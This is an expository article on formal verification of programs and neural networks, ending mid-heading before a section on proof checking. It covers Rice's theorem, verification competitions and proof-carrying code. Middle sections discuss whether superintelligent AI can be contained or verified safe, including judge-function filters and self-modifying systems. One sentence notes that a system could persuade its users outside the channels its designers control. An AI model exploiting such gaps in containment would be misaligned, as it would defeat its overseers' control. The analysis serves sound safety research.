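# Formal verification of programs and neural networks: checking one instance and verifying in general

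## Programs, properties and what verification means

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, circuit or neural network has a stated property for every input the statement covers. The idea dates from the 1960s, when programs were outgrowing what anyone could check by reading them or running them a few times. Its application to neural networks is much more recent, and the annual competition between neural network verification tools began in 2020.

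Engineers routinely verify particular programs and neural networks, even though no algorithm can verify every program and no known algorithm verifies every neural network quickly. These facts are compatible because verifying one instance is a different problem from verifying every instance. Some terms are needed to distinguish the two problems.

### Properties, specifications and instances

A *property* is a claim, either true or false, about what a program or network does. "This program returns the larger of two numbers" is a property. Engineers wrote another for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions: if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not output "clear of conflict".

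A *specification* is a property written in a formal language, together with the assumptions under which it should hold. It usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which constrains the outputs. For the ACAS Xu property, the precondition is a set of intervals for the five input measurements, so somebody has to choose the range of angles that counts as "directly ahead". Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, distinguish properties from specifications because people can have a property in mind but no adequate language to state it in. The translation can also be clumsy. One property they describe takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard format for network specifications.

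An *instance* is one particular program or network paired with one particular property. In the competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe, ACAS Xu supplies 186 instances: four properties apply to each of 45 networks, and six more apply to a single network each. (The competition also attaches a time limit to every instance.)

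### Testing and proof

Here is a program that takes two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger:

```
if a >= b:
    return a
return b
```

The specification for a program that returns the larger of two numbers is that, for all a and b, the result c is at least a, is at least b, and equals one of them. The last condition is easy to forget, but without it a program that returned |a| + |b| would pass. The University of Maryland's *Dafny Basics* has a verified program for the smaller of two numbers, whose specification has the same structure.

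A tester runs the program on some inputs and compares the results with the right answers. The pairs (3, 5), (5, 3) and (7, 7) all pass. If the programmer had written the first line as `if a - b >= 0`, the same three tests would pass, and so would any other test on ordinary-sized numbers. But on a machine with 32-bit integers, the difference between a = 2,000,000,000 and b = −2,000,000,000 is too large to store. On most machines the stored value wraps round to a negative number, and the program returns the smaller input.

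Trying every input amounts to a proof when there are finitely many inputs, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, but it is seldom practical. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers and calculated that trying all 2<sup>54</sup> multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Faster hardware has not made exhaustive testing much more practical. Two 32-bit inputs to the three-line program make 2<sup>64</sup> pairs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years.

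Dijkstra's remedy was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and to reason from its structure. For the three-line program the reasoning is short:

- If a ≥ b, the program returns a. Then c = a, which is at least a and, by assumption, at least b.
- Otherwise b > a, and the program returns b. Then c = b, which is at least b and greater than a.

These are the only two cases, so the specification holds for every pair, including untested ones. For the faulty version, the same argument fails at the word "otherwise", because b > a no longer follows when a − b ≥ 0 is false. The person doing the proof will find this failure only if they have modelled 32-bit arithmetic. With unbounded whole numbers, the subtraction cannot overflow and the proof goes through. A proof therefore covers every input, but only for the program as the proof describes it.

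Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automates much of this. The programmer writes preconditions and postconditions beside the code, and the tool tries to prove that every call that meets the preconditions also satisfies the postconditions when it returns. Its guide gives the example of a method that returns x + y and x − y, with the postcondition that the first result is greater than x and the second is less than x. The proof fails because y might be zero or negative. Once the programmer adds the precondition 0 < y, the tool accepts the method.

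### Neural networks and local robustness

A neural network is a program too, though training rather than a programmer sets the numbers in it. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant, and in most layers applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with one such layer has the form

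$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where x is a list of input numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. Deeper networks repeat the pattern.

The three-line program fits this form exactly, with three neurons:

$$\max(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$$

The first two terms always add up to a. The third adds b − a when b is larger and nothing otherwise. A proof again splits into cases, this time by whether the input to a ReLU is positive. An ACAS Xu network is built from the same parts, with 300 neurons in six layers.

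What usually goes missing with networks is the postcondition. Nobody can write a formula for "this is a picture of a cat", so nobody can prove that a classifier recognises cats. Researchers therefore often verify something weaker, *local robustness*: the classification stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of one given input. Suppose the network f outputs one score per class, and the top class is the one with the highest score. Then f is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

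$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon:\quad \arg\max_i f(x')_i = \arg\max_i f(x)_i$$

The bars measure distance. With the measure that competition benchmarks commonly use for images, the condition on the left means that no pixel value differs by more than ε. One benchmark in the 2026 competition sets ε at 2/255 or 8/255 for small colour photographs, which is 2 or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, put the property into a more convenient form, using the score of x's own class minus the score of each other class. The property holds if none of these differences is negative anywhere in the region (ties aside), so a verifier can look for a lower limit on them.

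Local robustness does not require the network's answer to be correct. A network that labels a photograph of a cat "dog", and keeps doing so under every small change, is locally robust at that photograph. Local robustness also concerns only one input. Global robustness, the corresponding claim about every possible input, is much harder to check, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the tools for checking it cannot handle networks as large as local tools can.

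### Verifiers, soundness and completeness

A verifier takes an instance and returns a verdict: the property holds, it is violated, or the answer is unknown. A *general verifier* is an algorithm meant to give the right answer for every instance in a class, such as all ReLU networks with linear constraints on their inputs and outputs.

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, and *complete* if it proves every true claim in its class, given enough time. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and a program that always answers "holds" is complete. Szász and colleagues give a less trivial example of a complete but unsound verifier, which searches for a counterexample by trial and error and answers "holds" if it finds none. It accepts every true property, because a true property has no counterexamples, but it also accepts any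 false property whose counterexamples the search missed.

Practical tools often give up completeness and keep soundness. They compute bounds on the network's outputs, and if every value within those bounds satisfies the specification, the network does too. *FAME* (2026) notes that the bounds may be too loose to prove a true property, in which case the tool's result is inconclusive. A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it can run as long as it needs, but it can also end inconclusively under a time limit.

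### Proof assistants and solvers

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs that a machine can check. In Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq, in development since 1984), a person writes definitions, perhaps a program, and a theorem, for instance that the program meets its specification. The person then builds the proof with commands called tactics. One tactic might split the problem into the cases a ≥ b and b > a, and another might prove a routine inequality. These steps produce a complete formal proof, which a small component called the *kernel* checks against the rules of the logic. According to the Lean reference manual, tactics can be elaborate and even buggy without threatening soundness, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The drawback is that someone or something has to come up with the proof, which takes human effort.

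An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver searches without that guidance. It takes a formula that combines logical connectives with arithmetic or other well-understood theories, and looks for values that make the formula true. It returns "sat" with such values, "unsat" if none exist, or "unknown" if it cannot decide. A small example from the University of Maryland uses the formula "(a or not b) and (not a or c)". Setting all three variables to false makes it true, so the answer is sat. If a must also be false and b true, the first bracket is false whatever c is, so the answer becomes unsat. To verify a program, one writes a formula that describes a counterexample, and unsat then means that no counterexample exists. For the three-line program, the formula would describe values of a, b and the resulting c such that c is less than a, or less than b, or equal to neither. Dafny uses the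 SMT solver Z3 in this way, and the network competition follows the same convention, in which "unsat" means that the property holds.

### Short certificates: P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how fast the work needed to answer them grows with the size of the input. The class *P* contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, which means the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Theorists use P as a rough stand-in for the questions that are feasible to answer on large inputs.

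A question is in *NP* if every yes answer has a certificate, which is extra data of polynomial length that lets a checker confirm the answer in polynomial time. One example is the question of whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. An assignment that does so is a certificate, because a checker can substitute the values and evaluate the formula. Finding such an assignment can be much harder. A formula with 100 variables has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible assignments, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to avoid an exponential search on every formula.

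A question is in *coNP* if every "no" answer has a short certificate. "Is this formula true under every assignment?" is in coNP because one assignment that makes the formula false certifies a "no". Listing all the assignments would certify a "yes", but the list is exponentially long, and nobody knows a form of proof that stays short for every formula. Questions in P are in both NP and coNP, because a checker can work out the answer without a certificate. Whether NP equals P and whether NP equals coNP are open problems, but most theorists expect that neither equality holds.

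Verification is asymmetric in the same way. An input that violates a property is a natural certificate that the property does not hold for all inputs. When the property does hold, there is no guarantee that every instance in a class has a short certificate, though a particular instance may have one, as the three-line program did with its two-case proof.

### Every case, or this one

Whether one general method can settle every case in a class is a different question from whether anyone can settle a particular case. The theorems on undecidability and worst-case difficulty answer the first question but mostly don't apply to the second. Someone may still be able to verify a particular program even though no algorithm verifies all programs, and verifying a hundred networks guarantees nothing about the next.

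Figures in Ladner and colleagues show how much easier individual instances can be than the worst case in their class. To build a deliberately hard benchmark, one competition team ran α,β-CROWN, the tool that went on to win in 2026, on 60,000 local-robustness instances with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It proved or disproved robustness in about 95% of them and timed out on 2,994. For one of the six networks, 14% of instances timed out. The networks came from training methods designed to make such proofs easier, so the 95% would not carry over to networks in general, but each result still holds for its own instance, however hard the worst case is.

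### What a verdict entitles one to believe

"Violated" is the easiest verdict to trust, because it should come with an input that anyone can run through the network. In the competition, a tool that claims a violation has to supply this input, and the organisers run it themselves. This establishes that the property is false, but not how common the failures are. The check is unreliable only when an output lies within a rounding error of the limit, because the tool's arithmetic and the organisers' may then disagree. For this reason, since 2026 a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup> no longer counts as evidence against another tool's verdict of "holds".

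A "holds" result means that no input covered by the specification breaks the property, provided that the verifier is sound. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that includes claimed violations without a valid counterexample. Agate had 955, but this count means little because its author presents the tool as unfinished. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one, alongside 3,164 correct results. A user can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "holds" result comes with no such input. Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to supply a checkable proof with each "holds" as a longer-term goal. Even a correct proof usually applies to the network computed with exact real numbers, and Szász and colleagues show that the network can behave differently on actual hardware,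 which rounds them.

An "unknown" verdict does not indicate whether the property holds. The property may be false with a counterexample that is hard to find, or true with a proof that the tool could not find in the time it had. The guide to Dafny gives the same two explanations for a failed proof and notes that telling them apart can be difficult. The competition's scoring makes "unknown" the sensible answer in most doubtful cases. A correct verdict scores 10 points, "unknown" scores none, and an incorrect verdict loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than about 94% of the time.

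## Why no algorithm verifies every program, and what that leaves open for one

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to almost any question about what a program computes. These results rule out a general verifier for programs. They limit proofs about one particular program much less, a difference that people often overlook when they cite these results in arguments about AI.

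### From halting to Rice's theorem

Turing's proof starts by supposing that the algorithm exists. Call it `halts(p, x)`, and let it always answer correctly whether program p halts on input x. One program's text can be another program's input, as happens in a compiler, so one can write:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass      # loop forever
    return 0
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will halt, and returns 0 if `halts` predicts that it won't. The prediction is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists.

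Rice's theorem is about functions. Some programs run forever on some inputs, so in general a program computes a *partial function*, which has a value only for the inputs on which the program halts. A property of these functions is *non-trivial* if some program computes a function that has it and some program computes a function that lacks it. The theorem is then:

> For any non-trivial property P of the partial functions that programs compute, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has P.

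P is a property of the function a program computes, so two programs that give the same results on every input either both have P or both lack it. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) calls such properties semantic and all others syntactic. "Returns the larger of two numbers" is semantic. "Has fewer than 100 lines" and "halts within five steps on input 0" are syntactic, and both are easy to decide, the second by running the program for five steps.

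The standard proof, which appears in an appendix to Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), is a reduction. It shows that an algorithm for deciding P could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm `has_P` decides P, and someone wants to know whether program p halts on input x.

1. Consider the empty function, which has no values because its program never halts on any input. Assume for now that it lacks P.
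2. Since P is non-trivial, some program g computes a function that has P.
3. Write a new program that runs p on x, ignores the result, and then does what g does:

```
def wrapper(y):
    p(x)
    return g(y)
```

4. If p halts on x, `wrapper` behaves exactly like g on every y, so its function has P.
5. If p runs forever on x, `wrapper` never reaches its second line. It computes the empty function, which lacks P.
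6. So `has_P` answers "yes" for `wrapper` exactly when p halts on x.

`has_P` works from the text of `wrapper`, so `wrapper` never has to be run. `has_P` would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. If the empty function has P, the same argument works with a g that lacks P, and `has_P` returns "no" exactly when p halts.

For the property "returns the larger of two numbers", g can be the three-line program from the previous section. Most safety properties need the other version of the proof, because a program that runs forever without doing anything satisfies them.

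### One verifier for all programs, or some verifier for each

Rice's theorem denies that a single verifier V is right about every program p. It does not deny that for each program some verifier is right. The two claims differ only in the order of "there is" and "for all":

$$\text{false: } \exists V\ \forall p\ \ V(p)\text{ is correct} \qquad\qquad \text{true: } \forall p\ \exists V\ \ V(p)\text{ is correct}$$

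The claim on the right is trivially true. For any single program, either a verifier that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" gives the right answer. The same goes for any finite collection of programs, since a table of the right answers counts as an algorithm. As Fox stresses, the theorem concerns an algorithm that works for every function and leaves open whether an algorithm can settle a particular function.

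A single program's behaviour is not undecidable, because either a verifier that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is right about it. But there may be no way of knowing which. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has proved or refuted it, so nobody knows whether the program halts. For one program, the useful questions are whether a proof exists from axioms people accept, and whether anyone can find it.

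The busy beaver game shows that a problem no algorithm can solve in general may still be solvable in a particular case. It uses Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite table of rules. An n-state machine has n such rules, and BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually halts. No algorithm computes BB(n) for every n, because anyone who knew BB(n) could settle whether an n-state machine halts by running it for that many steps. For a fixed n, though, there are finitely many machines, and Quanta Magazine (2025) describes simulating each one and looking for signs that it will never halt, such as a repeating loop. Researchers have done this for all five-state machines and proved the value of BB(5) in Rocq. In February 2026 they were still working through the unsettled six-state machines, according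 to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin, *TMBR* (2026).

### Programs that a given theory cannot settle

The halting problem also implies a limit that applies to single programs. Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, such as the set theory ZF, on which most mathematics can rest. Assume that T is sound, meaning it proves only true statements about programs, and effectively axiomatised, meaning a program can list all of T's proofs.

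Suppose T proved "p never halts on x" in every case where that is true. Then consider a procedure that alternates between running p on x for one step and listing one more proof from T. If p halts, the run eventually ends. If p never halts, a proof of that fact eventually appears in the list, and because T is sound, no such proof appears for a program that does halt. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is a program p and an input x such that p runs forever on x and T has no proof of it.

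This argument does not identify the program, but Gödel's 1931 work supplies an example. The program lists the proofs of T and halts if it finds a proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the program runs forever. Proving in T that it runs forever would amount to proving in T that T is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent, effectively axiomatised theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

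Such programs can be small. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built a Turing machine with 7,910 states that ZF, if sound, cannot prove either to halt or to run forever. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists smaller ones: 748 states later that year, 643 in 2024, 432 in August 2025, and then a rapid series in October 2026 that reached 215 on the 21st. The argument for the 7,910-state machine relies on a result of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. The three latest machines, with 254, 230 and 215 states, each have a formal verification in Rocq, which their makers wrote with the help of AI systems.

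According to the records, the smallest n for which ZF cannot determine BB(n) is between 6 and 215. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

The behavior of each of these machines can still be proved in a stronger theory. For example, if one adds the axiom "ZF is consistent" to ZF, the enlarged theory proves that the 215-state machine never halts. One could even add "this machine never halts" as an axiom. Every sound theory leaves some program unsettled, but another sound theory settles that program. A proof from a new axiom is only as convincing as the reasons for accepting the axiom. Most mathematicians think ZF is consistent, so they have good reason to believe that the machine runs forever, even though they cannot prove it in ZF.

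### Ways around Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to languages in which one can write any program, including `wrapper`, so one way around it is to restrict the language. A reply to the forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* points out that in languages such as Idris and Coq (now Rocq), every program that passes the type checker halts. The checker also rejects some programs that do halt, because it cannot recognise that they do.

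Guaranteed halting does not make every other property decidable, however. Take any program p and input x, and write:

```
def step_count(y):
    run p on x for len(y) steps
    if p has halted: return 1
    return 0
```

This program always halts, and quickly. It returns 0 for every text y exactly when p never halts on x, so no algorithm can determine, for every program of this form, whether it always returns 0. This is because y can be any length. If a program always halts and its inputs come from a fixed finite set, one can in principle try them all, so every property of its outputs is decidable. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of inputs is such a program, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it, and the obstacle is the time that verification takes.

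A verifier can also avoid this limit by answering "unknown" for some programs. Rice's theorem allows a sound verifier to settle a great many programs, but it must leave infinitely many unsettled. If it left only finitely many, adding a table of the missing answers would make it complete, and it could then be used to solve the halting problem.

One can also refuse any program that comes without a proof. Checking a supplied proof is much easier than deciding whether one exists. The programmer then has to find the proof, and may be unable to even when the program is correct.

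### Containing an AI system

In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues published *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, which applied these theorems to AI and received a lot of press attention. Their argument has roughly these steps:

- No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will do something unsafe.
- A superintelligent system would be general enough to run any program as a subroutine.
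- To guarantee that the system is safe, one would therefore have to guarantee the safety of arbitrary programs, which is impossible.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts the undecidability result and illustrates it with a version of `wrapper` that runs another program and then calls an unsafe function. But engineers are interested in particular programs, and some of those are completely predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

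Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this, so they assume that the system might run arbitrary subroutines. CSER answers that designers could build a system that doesn't, and that a system which ran arbitrary programs for no reason would hardly count as superintelligent. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people choose which programs to carry out according to some logic.

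The step from "can run any program" to "no guarantee is possible" is also weak. An operating system runs whatever its users install, yet CSER cites a verified operating system as one of the successes. A proof that one process cannot write to another's memory covers every process, because the system blocks the write whichever program attempts it. For an AI system, a proof of this kind would cover only effects that pass through a channel the designers control. It would not cover, for instance, what the system persuades its users to do.

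Fox disputes the argument's first step, because Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties and he doubts that intelligence is one. He suggests that people would think ChatGPT less intelligent if it took a year to answer each question, even if its answers were the same. A property that includes a limit on running time is syntactic, because for any fast program there is a slow one that computes the same function. So Rice's theorem alone cannot show that intelligence, or a safety property that includes a time limit, is undecidable.

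This is correct, but it is of limited help. Fox proves that some syntactic properties are undecidable and concludes only that the question is open. A time limit also often makes no difference to decidability, as `step_count` shows. It runs fast on every input, yet no algorithm can determine for every program of its form whether it ever returns 1. If returning 1 is unsafe, then "fast and safe" is syntactic and still undecidable, at least when inputs can be any length.

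### Building from proven parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose that developers instead start with a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and operations that provably preserve it. Every system built from these also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. The researchers also want every system to halt after a bounded number of steps.

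One simple construction is a filter. A *judge function* takes the system's input and output and returns true or false. If it returns false, the system instead returns a fallback output that passes the judge function. As long as the underlying model halts, the combined system never returns an output that fails the judge function. The proof is trivial and doesn't require understanding the model.

All the difficulty moves into the judge, which has to capture what people want and be computable. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that the guarantee can fail when a language model runs in a loop as an agent, because the judge assesses one output at a time and the loop might never end. A counter can force the agent to stop, but a series of acceptable actions can still have an unacceptable result. Their claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable is true for their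 networks, whose inputs have a fixed length of L bits and so only 2<sup>L</sup> possible values, but it is false for halting programs in general, as `step_count` shows.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but argues that this reply fails for a general AI system that rewrites its own code, because a developer would need a guarantee for whatever finite system comes next. The paper cites Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. But this theorem, like Rice's, rules out only an algorithm that works for every case. A particular sentence can still have a short proof that covers all finite structures at once.

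In the paper's main new theorem, self-modification is an algorithm Φ that takes a program and returns its next version. For suitable choices of Φ, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether Φ leaves its safety status (safe or unsafe) unchanged. The proof, which applies Rice's theorem to this new property, is sound. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even if the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be.

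That conclusion doesn't follow, and the paper contains a counterexample. There, "safe" means halting on every input, and Φ always returns a version that runs forever on every input except possibly 0. Every next version is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The difficulty was entirely in determining whether the current version is safe, which the conclusion assumes is known.

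A developer would have one starting program and one method of updating it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply if the permitted changes are restricted, though this limits self-improvement, but goes too far in claiming that only a system whose function has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee. Suppose each new version returns the previous version's output plus one. The function changes at every step, but if the first version halts on every input, so do all the others. Realistic updates would be far harder to reason about, and a developer might well find no proof for them, but that would have to be shown for those particular updates.

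Another theorem in the paper concerns "bounded verification schemes" that check only a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs and accept the program if that behaviour is correct. It states that for each such scheme, one can construct an evolving system that is never safe but that the scheme accepts at every stage. The theorem makes Dijkstra's point about testing, and it does not apply to a verifier that reasons from the program's text.

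### AI systems as verifiers

The dispute so far has been about verifying AI systems, but Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, consider an AI system that does the verifying. The system receives a program and answers "halts on every input", "does not halt on every input" or "don't know". They call the system *safe* if it never makes a false claim, *trusted* if people assume that it is safe, and an *AGI* if it can solve every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once.

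The simplest version of the proof assumes that A always halts and gives the same answer each time. It uses a close relative of `contrary`:

```
def goedel_program():
    if A(goedel_program) == "halts":
        while True: pass
    return 0
```

If A answered "halts", the program would loop forever and the answer would be false. A safe system therefore never gives that answer, so the program returns 0. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can use this reasoning to prove that the program halts, but A cannot report it. A later version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and extends the result to other non-trivial semantic properties, such as never entering a harmful state.

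Unlike Rice's theorem, this result identifies a specific program that a specific verifier cannot settle. It also has a finite form. For any number T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but a safe and trusted A that runs for far fewer than T steps can only answer "don't know" about that program.

The gap is narrow, though. The program is built to defeat A, and a different system could verify it, although Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the new system would have its own troublesome program. They also note that A could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. The proof doesn't give humans special insight either, since their proof depends on an assumption about A. "Safe" here means only that A makes no false claims. The theorem shows that a sound verifier must sometimes answer "unknown" when the truth is easy for others to see, but it doesn't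 prevent anyone from proving that a given AI system has a given property.

### Screening many candidates

A reasonable objection to this emphasis on particular programs is that a research programme yields many candidate systems, and the developer has to accept the safe ones and reject the rest. Developers don't choose one program in advance and try to prove it safe. If the candidates could be almost anything, this looks a lot like verifying arbitrary programs, and a proof about one candidate is little help with the others.

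Rice's theorem applies only to a class of programs broad enough to contain `wrapper` for every choice of p and x. The candidate networks that one training method produces, with a fixed architecture and input size, are not such a class. Screening also doesn't require a verdict on every candidate. A developer with a sound verifier can keep the systems that have a proof and discard those for which the answer is "unknown". Trying thousands of candidates this way does not make a false acceptance more likely, whereas trying thousands against a fixed set of tests favours systems that happen to pass those tests.

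The objection still matters if the verifier returns "unknown" for nearly every candidate. A programmer usually has a reason for believing that a loop ends, and can spell it out in a proof. Training provides no such reason, so the developer has to find a proof from scratch or train the system in a way that makes proofs easier. How many candidates would pass depends on the training method, the verifier and the property, and can't be derived from a theorem about arbitrary programs. α,β-CROWN's 95% in the previous section is a poor guide to that number, because it was for local robustness, a much weaker property than safety.

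## Finding a proof and checking a proof

In the mid-1990s George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University built a system called *proof-carrying code*, which gets around Rice's theorem by refusing any program that comes without a proof. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), they used it to let an operating system run machine code from untrusted users.

The main example of proof-carrying code was the packet filter, a small routine that examines each incoming network packet and determines whether to pass it to a user's application. Filters run fastest inside the operating system, but a faulty one could overwrite anything there. The usual protections check memory accesses while the filter runs, which slows the processing of every packet. Proof-carrying code replaces these repeated checks with one check before the filter first runs.

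### How proof-carrying code works

1. The host publishes a safety policy. This contains a precondition, which the host promises to make true before it calls the code, the axioms and rules that a proof may use, and a *formula generator*, a procedure that turns code into a logical formula.
2. The supplier writes the code and runs the generator on it. If the resulting formula is true, the code never breaks the policy.
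3. The supplier proves the formula and sends the code and the proof together.
4. The host runs the generator again, on the code it received, and checks that the proof really proves that formula. If it does, the host runs the code with no further checks.

The policy for packet filters lets the code read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, so that it always finishes. The policy also protects certain processor registers.

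The generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards. For each instruction it calculates what must be true beforehand for everything from that point on to be safe:

- Before an assignment `x = e`, whatever the later code needs must hold with e in place of x.
- Before a read, the policy must allow reading from that address, and whatever the later code needs must hold.
- Before a branch, each route's needs must hold if the program takes that route.

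### An array read, worked through

Suppose a supplier sends a routine that adds up the contents of a packet, eight bytes at a time. The packet starts at address a and is n bytes long.

```
    s = 0
    i = 0
L:  if i >= n: return s
    s = s + memory[a + i]
    i = i + 8
    goto L
```

Write rd(x) for "the policy allows reading at address x". A precondition modelled on the one for packet filters is

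$$\mathrm{Pre}:\quad n < 2^{32} \ \text{ and, for all } j,\ \ (0 \le j < n \text{ and } 8 \text{ divides } j) \Rightarrow \mathrm{rd}(a + j)$$

The loop is a problem for the generator, because working backwards through a loop never ends. The supplier therefore has to provide a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches L. This one is enough:

$$\mathrm{Inv}(i):\quad \mathrm{Pre} \ \text{ and } \ i \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ 8 \text{ divides } i$$

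It repeats Pre because the generator treats the code after L as a separate program, with the invariant as its only assumption.

The jump back to L needs Inv(i). Before `i = i + 8`, that becomes Inv(i + 8). The read adds rd(a + i), and both are needed only if i < n, because otherwise the routine returns. The formula for the whole routine has one part for reaching the loop and one for going round it:

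$$\forall a, n:\ \ \mathrm{Pre} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Inv}(0)$$

$$\forall a, n, i:\ \ \mathrm{Inv}(i) \Rightarrow \big(i < n \Rightarrow \mathrm{rd}(a + i) \text{ and } \mathrm{Inv}(i + 8)\big)$$

Both parts are easy to prove. Zero is a multiple of 8, which gives Inv(0). If Inv(i) holds and i < n, then i meets the conditions on j in Pre, so the read is allowed. Since i is below 2<sup>32</sup>, adding 8 cannot overflow a 64-bit register, so the result is another non-negative multiple of 8.

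If the programmer had written `i > n` in the test, the second part would also require rd(a + n), which Pre doesn't provide, and no proof would exist. If the invariant omitted "8 divides i", the supplier couldn't prove the formula either, even though the program is safe. The host doesn't need to trust the invariant, because proving the formula includes proving that the invariant holds at the start and after every pass.

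Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) works through a longer loop that adds up a list of integers and pairs of integers. Its invariant is that one register holds a list of the right type and another holds an integer. Simple rules were enough to find this invariant because the policy was only about types. But Necula considers finding invariants very difficult in general, and the main obstacle to producing proofs.

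### The packet-filter experiments

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and measured them on a 175 MHz workstation. (IP, ARP and TCP are network protocols.)

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Total size, bytes | Checking time, ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
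| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The total includes the code, a proof about three times as large as the code, and a table for decoding the proof. Finding a proof without help took the prover 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it. The researchers describe their prover as a toy. It sometimes got stuck until a programmer supplied a fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0.

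The filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalent ones in the standard interpreted system. After 1,200 packets, the TCP filter had saved as much time as it took to check its proof. Compared with a method that inserts safety checks into the machine code, which was much closer in speed, the filter needed 28,000 packets to make up that time, or about half a minute of traffic on the university's network.

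None of the four filters has a loop, so the researchers also tried a 39-instruction routine with one, which computes a checksum for packet headers. Its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand. These programs were small and the safety policy was simple, and Necula doubted that proving finished code safe would scale to programs of realistic size. He thought compilers that produce proofs as they translate code were more promising.

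### Why tampering does no harm

If someone alters the code on its way to the host, the formula usually changes, because the host computes it from the code that arrives. The old proof then no longer fits. In the array example, replacing `i = i + 8` with `i = i + 16` changes Inv(i + 8) to Inv(i + 16). The host rejects the routine even though it is still safe, and would accept it with a new proof.

If the attacker replaces `s = s + memory[a + i]` with `s = s - memory[a + i]`, the formula stays the same because `s` does not appear in it. The host accepts the routine, which still reads only the memory it is allowed to read but now computes the wrong sum. An attacker could also replace both the code and the proof, but the host would accept them only if the new proof were valid, in which case the new code would obey the policy too.

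The host is therefore safe whoever wrote the code, but the supplier has no guarantee that the host runs what the supplier sent. If the policy doesn't restrict the filter's result, an attacker can substitute a filter that rejects every packet. A digital signature shows who sent the code and that nobody has changed it, but not that the code is safe.

### Why checking is easier

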